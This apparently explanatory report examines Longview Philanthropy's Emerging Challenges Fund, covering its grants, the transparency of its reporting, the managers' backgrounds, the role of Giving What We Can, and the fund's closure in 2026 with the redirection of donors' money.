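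All eight updates are favourable or neutral, although hits-based giving expects some grants to fail. All eight projects may have gone well, but the summaries probably include only the best thing that happened in each. Some of the claims are also large. According to one update, a Nuclear Threat Initiative workshop on state bioweapons programmes, which the grant paid for, shaped an international treaty, but the update doesn't explain how. The line on the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics gives the grant's purpose but no results. The Carnegie Endowment's update comes closest to reporting a mixed result, since the project set out to compare the paths to nuclear war and found that nobody can estimate them with much confidence.

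The four recipients from December 2022 were not on the list, so the donor who had asked for news of those grants did not get it there.

GWWC had reported the same amounts for the August 2023 grants, so the starred figures appear to be the ECF's own share and not the total that a project received. Starred projects took 62% of the ECF's money in 2023. In 2024 the only star was on Pacific Forum's $50,000, where it meant that the ECF and Longview's partners had funded the project jointly. Donors to the fund were therefore supporting more work in 2024 that Longview's other donors were not also funding, as a donor worried about fungibility would want. However, a star shows only money that Longview controlled or recommended, so an unstarred project could still have had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Some of the 2023 projects may also have received their extra money after the ECF's grant, in which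 case the 2024 recipients had had less time to receive such money.

Longview said that each new grant's entry in the 2024 report covered the project, its theory of change and the organisation's track record. This is more than the one-sentence reasons in the August 2023 report, but all three topics mainly belong to the case for a grant. Longview did not list risks, downsides or reasons for doubt among the contents, so the report probably did little to answer GWWC's criticism.

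### The 2025 grants

Longview released its 2025 report shortly before appealing for donations on the forum on 19 November 2025. Longview said that 2,171 donors had contributed $1.5 million in 2025 and that the fund had made six grants from this money. The donor count may be a running total, because the closing message on Longview's fund page gives only "more than 2,000" donors for the fund's whole life.

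In the appeal, Longview described the six grants by theme and referred readers to the report for the rest. Some recipients worked on the governance of advanced AI in the United States and Europe, including by bringing skilled people into government and arranging US-Chinese discussions of AI and arms control. Others researched what AI systems can do, whether they could speed up the misuse of biology, and the wider effects of rapid AI progress. Two of these themes match the 2024 grants to Horizon and Pacific Forum, so Longview may have renewed those grants. The entry *Longview Philanthropy* in the Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-written reference site, connects Panoplia Laboratories with the fund and describes Panoplia's work as assessing the potential for AI misuse. That fits the biological theme, but it is weak evidence that Panoplia received one of the six grants.

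The fund's listed grants up to the end of 2024 add up to about $2.2 million, and Longview put the lifetime total at more than $3.5 million when it announced the closure. That leaves roughly $1.3 million or more for the later grants. If all of it went to the six, they averaged over $200,000 each, compared with an average of $82,000 in the fund's first year.

All six grants, as Longview described them, related to AI. In 2022, GWWC's condition for no longer spreading the money across causes was that one had proved clearly better than the others. Longview's appeal did not tell donors that AI had met this condition. The change may have been right, given how fast AI was advancing, and Longview had another fund for nuclear work, but someone who gave because the fund covered three kinds of risk would have wanted an explanation.

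Longview called the 2025 report a "top-level overview" of the fund and its grants. An overview can include the main objection to each grant, but the phrase does not suggest the full weighing of pros and cons that Townsend had in mind.

### Reports for the public and reports for large donors

The ECF was a small part of Longview's work. Longview directed more than $50 million to over 50 projects in 2025, and it told donors giving more than $100,000 that its main offering was access to its private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* gives the largest sum disclosed for any of these funds. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the frontier AI fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, about three times what the ECF granted in four years. Longview offers the report on those grants only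 to potential donors of more than $100,000.

Longview says that sending reports directly to donors allows the private funds to support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". This is plainly right for confidential projects, since a group that is quietly advising officials, or studying how someone might misuse biology, may be unable to do its work if a funder describes it publicly. The argument is weaker for projects that are merely risky, because a funder can tell the public that a project will probably fail and explain why it is worth trying anyway. The LTFF made many speculative grants and still published accounts of them that Townsend found more even-handed than the ECF's.

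The donors with the most money therefore also got the most candid information. This makes some sense, since a person deciding whether to give $1 million to a project needs to hear the objections first, while the ECF's donors had left the choice to Longview. But small donors were less able to find out the objections for themselves. The private grants also mattered to them, because many ECF grants were fungible. On its page about the fund, *Longview Philanthropy*, GWWC suggested that donors look at what the large funders supported to see whether they shared those funders' values, but added that many of Longview's recommendations were not public.

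## The fund's managers, Longview's specialists and the closure, 2026

Small donors who couldn't see most of Longview's reasoning had to rely on the people who chose the grants. In November 2026, Longview Philanthropy still named four of its staff as the ECF's managers, below the notice that it was closing the fund.

Simran Dhaliwal, the chief executive, coordinates Longview's research, grantmaking and advice to donors. She was previously a research analyst at Goldman Sachs, where her two-person team won recognition in 2018 as the best stockpickers among London's bank and brokerage analysts. As a student at Oxford, she went to a GWWC talk that introduced her to the idea of using evidence to do the most good.

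Carl Robichaud directs Longview's nuclear weapons policy programme. Robichaud led nuclear security grantmaking for more than a decade at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that gives over $30 million a year for work on international peace and security. Judging by the four biographies, nobody else on the list had comparable grantmaking experience before joining Longview.

Matthew Gentzel is an officer in the same programme, and he and Robichaud also manage Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. He previously worked largely on AI, as a policy researcher with OpenAI, an analyst at the US Department of Defense, and director of research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government.

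Zach Freitas-Groff investigates AI grants. He has a doctorate in economics from Stanford, and before that he was a research analyst at two organisations that study global poverty.

These are strong backgrounds, but they don't match the fund's spending very well. Two of the four managers work on nuclear weapons, yet nuclear projects received less than a sixth of the money in the fund's listed grants through 2024, even counting the unofficial talks between the United States and China. AI received well over half, and all six grants in 2025 related to it. Gentzel's earlier career makes the mismatch smaller. None of the four biographies mentions work on biosecurity. By 2026, then, Longview had a decent answer to the doubts Nuño Sempere raised in 2022 about the managers' background in AI, but it still had no answer on biosecurity.

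Aidan O'Gara was probably a fifth manager until shortly before the closure. Granted AI's copy of Longview Philanthropy's earlier page for the fund, from around June 2026, includes O'Gara's biography alongside those of the other four. An aggregator's copy is weak evidence on its own, and although Longview Philanthropy's *Aidan O'Gara*, an official biography online in August 2026, confirms that O'Gara was an AI program officer and led the organisation's grantmaking on US AI policy, it doesn't mention the ECF. O'Gara had previously researched machine learning and AI policy at several institutes, including the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI. That work is closer to what the fund was paying for in 2025 than anything in Freitas-Groff's biography. By the end of November, O'Gara was no longer on Longview's staff list either.

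### The specialists who were not managers

Most of Longview's AI specialists were not managers of the fund. Longview Philanthropy's *About*, its staff page as of 30 November 2026, lists ten people in the AI programme, and Freitas-Groff is the only ECF manager among them. Michael Aird, who leads the programme, joined around the start of 2026, so Longview may have seen no point in adding him as a manager of a fund it was about to close.

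Longview's AI staff specialize by topic. Ajay Karpur leads grantmaking on AI security, which means stopping anyone from stealing or sabotaging the most advanced AI systems and stopping the systems from copying themselves out of their developers' control. Will Hodgkins leads on technical AI governance, which includes compute verification (ways to check how companies or states are using AI chips), and Luke Marks investigates grants on the same subject. Kendrea Beers focuses on US AI policy. Austin Smith works on digital minds, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Freitas-Groff also works on digital minds, along with AI governance in middle powers and how to make the future go better once AI has transformed society.

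None of Freitas-Groff's specialisms obviously matches the themes of the 2025 grants, such as bringing skilled people into government or testing what AI systems can do. Somebody else at Longview probably investigated many of those grants, which would fit GWWC's statement that everyone on Longview's team played a role in the fund. That is reasonable, since a specialist in US policy should look at grants for US policy, but it makes the list of managers a poor guide to whose judgement a donor was relying on. The four managers' biographies contained a lot about nuclear security and almost nothing about the people who knew most about AI.

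In the nuclear programme, the fund's managers and Longview's specialists were largely the same people. The programme has four people, Robichaud, Gentzel, Max Hoell and Shane Ward, all of whom investigate grants or support those who do.

### The missing biosecurity team

Longview's staff page lists no biosecurity team, although the ECF covered engineered pathogens throughout its existence. Between December 2022 and December 2023, the fund made four grants purely for biosecurity, totaling $290,000. Longview's pages on the fund, its staff and its grantmaking don't name anyone who investigated these grants.

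Longview Philanthropy still presents biosecurity as one of its three grantmaking areas, with grants meant to prevent and prepare for future pandemics. On its staff page, it says that its AI and nuclear programmes also direct money to people who reduce biological threats. Longview's *Biosecurity*, which makes the case for work on better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and early detection of pathogens, refers interested philanthropists to Dhaliwal rather than to a specialist. Mariam Kvaratskhelia, who supports the grantmakers and advisers with research and communications on all three subjects, is the only person whose job description on the staff page mentions biosecurity.

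The staff page lists who worked at Longview in 2026, not 2023, so a biosecurity specialist could have worked on the early grants and then left. Generalists may instead have handled them with help from Longview's outside advisers, though Townsend doesn't say so in the evaluation.

The lack of a biosecurity team may also help explain why biosecurity had almost disappeared from the fund by 2024. The European grants left less money for it that year, but a funder with a team looking for AI projects and nobody looking full-time for biosecurity projects will also tend to find more AI projects. If that happened, the fund's mix of causes depended partly on whom Longview had hired, and its donors had no way to know this.

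### Advisers, and what Giving What We Can contributed

Longview lists an advisory board on its staff page but doesn't describe it as overseeing the ECF or approving grants. Its members are Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation; Luke Ding, an investor and philanthropist; and Taryn Jensen, who manages relationships at the Giving Pledge, a campaign in which very wealthy people promise to give away most of their money. They are sensible people to consult about how rich donors think, but nothing in their listed roles suggests that they would assess a far-UVC trial or a test of an AI system.

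The outside experts who discussed individual grants are a separate, much larger group. Longview describes its expert advisers as people who run some of the largest foundations, hold high government office or publish scientific research, but it doesn't say which of them advised on the ECF.

The role of GWWC's researchers is less clear, because Longview and GWWC describe it differently. Longview credits them with "input" into the fund's grants, but doesn't explain what the input was or when they gave it. GWWC wrote on its platform's page for the fund that Longview had been "fully responsible for the fund" since November 2023. In an evaluation from that month, Townsend described the fund as "completely owned" by Longview.

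The two accounts can both be true. The input may have come before November 2023, while GWWC still helped run the fund, or GWWC's researchers may have kept offering comments while Longview made every decision. The first explanation seems more likely, since GWWC stepped back to judge the fund impartially, and advising on new grants would have compromised that impartiality. But neither organisation gives an example of a grant that GWWC's researchers suggested, changed or opposed, so it is unclear what their "input" involved.

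GWWC also kept a financial role. According to Granted AI's copy of the fund's page, donations made to the ECF through GWWC's website were legally donations to GWWC, though all the money went out on Longview's recommendations. GWWC was also a large source of money through its Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists transfers to the ECF of about $422,000, £105,000 and €32,000 between March and October 2025, around $600,000 in total. The July dollar transfer was $325,156.

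If the $1.5 million that Longview Philanthropy reported for 2025 includes GWWC's transfers, about 40% of it came through a single fund whose managers had evaluated the ECF once, in 2023. Many individual donors gave to that fund, so the ECF could still fairly claim broad support, but a large share of its income depended on GWWC continuing to recommend it.

To protect its judgement from donors' influence, Longview has a policy of refusing donations from companies and industry bodies with a direct commercial interest in its fields, including the leading AI companies, and from their founders, board members and the foundations they control. Donors also can't direct or approve its evaluations of grants. This policy is stricter than many funders' policies, and it supports the claim that ECF money could help recipients show their independence from industry. The policy doesn't mention ordinary employees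 of AI companies, who could presumably have given to the ECF through GWWC like anyone else.

### Why Longview closed the fund

The fund closed to donors fairly suddenly. Giving What We Can's April 2026 newsletter, *April news*, still included the ECF among its recommended programmes. By mid-July, Longview had posted the closure notice and the fund was no longer taking new donations.

Longview gave two reasons for closing the fund. A public fund that covers several causes takes "sustained time and attention" to run well, and Longview thinks it has more to offer as an adviser to major donors. It called the decision difficult.

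The second reason is plausible. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and the $1.5 million contributed to the ECF that year was equivalent to about 2.5% of that. Dividing the ECF's 2025 contributions by the 2,171 donors Longview reported gives an average of about $690, so a single donor at the $100,000 threshold for Longview's private funds gives as much as roughly 145 ECF donors. Each ECF donor might reasonably expect a public report, an explanation of the grants and answers to their questions, so an organisation that wants to move as much money as possible has a reason to focus on larger donors.

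The first reason needs more explanation than Longview gave. The fund ran no search of its own and GWWC's platform handled the donations, so in principle it should have needed few resources to run. Longview was not short of staff either. It went from four grantmakers in early 2025 to ten by January 2026. It had 24 staff in late 2025 and planned to exceed 35 during 2026. Its staff page listed 35 at the end of November, not counting its founder, Natalie Cargill.

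Much of the effort of running the fund probably went into the work that made it public. Longview had to pick out the grants that passed the fund's extra tests, write them up for non-specialists and report later on what they had achieved. Covering several causes added to the work, because Longview had to keep up with biosecurity without a team for it. When it wrote about running such a fund "well", it may have been quietly admitting that it couldn't do all this to the standard it wanted. It published no estimate of the staff time involved, so it's unclear whether a simpler fund, with shorter reports and only AI grants, would have been worth keeping.

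A lack of donors doesn't seem to have been the problem. Donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, more than the fund had granted in any year up to then.

Small donors can still support Longview's four nuclear specialists through its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which Giving What We Can lists on its platform. But the Frontier AI Fund is for donors giving more than $100,000, so small donors can no longer support Longview's much larger AI team, which worked on the risk that received most of the ECF's money.

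### The last donations and the final round

Donations already on their way could still count if GWWC received them by 30 September 2026. Longview planned one last round of grants in late 2026 and a final report before the end of the year. It had not posted the report as of 21 November. The total of more than $3.5 million comes from the closure notice, which predates that last round, so the final figure should be higher. The Risks and Resilience Fund alone had sent the ECF about $128,000, £54,000 and €29,000 in March and June 2026, and much of this was presumably unspent when Longview announced the closure.

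Giving What We Can (GWWC) removed the ECF from its platform and was to contact donors with recurring gifts. When GWWC removes a program, it generally tries to inform these donors and switches their gifts to its own fund for the same cause area, though donors can change this, according to its *What happens when a program is removed*. For the ECF, the replacement would be the Risks and Resilience Fund.

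Longview pointed donors to the same fund, but said it had not evaluated the fund in depth. The advice was a little circular, because the Risks and Resilience Fund had been passing its money to the ECF and to the LTFF, which EA Funds was replacing with a new Transformative AI Fund. Donations made before October would still go partly to the ECF's final round, and the fund had not yet decided where later donations would go.

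If GWWC's evaluation of the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund goes well, that fund will probably get some, but not all, of the donations received in the last quarter of 2026, because GWWC wants to serve donors with a range of views about which risks matter most. The rest will wait for the evaluations planned for early 2027, and GWWC expects to resume quarterly grants from the second quarter of that year. GWWC argues that waiting serves donors better than making a less informed choice sooner. A delay of a few months is reasonable for that purpose, though less attractive to someone who thinks the risks from AI are growing quickly. For donors who don't want to wait, GWWC lists the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, but it hasn't evaluated any of them and so doesn't recommend them.

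If no evaluator passes, GWWC expects its own research team to choose the grants, in consultation with experts, until it finds an evaluator it can rely on. Townsend admitted in 2023 that the team had limited expertise in the field.
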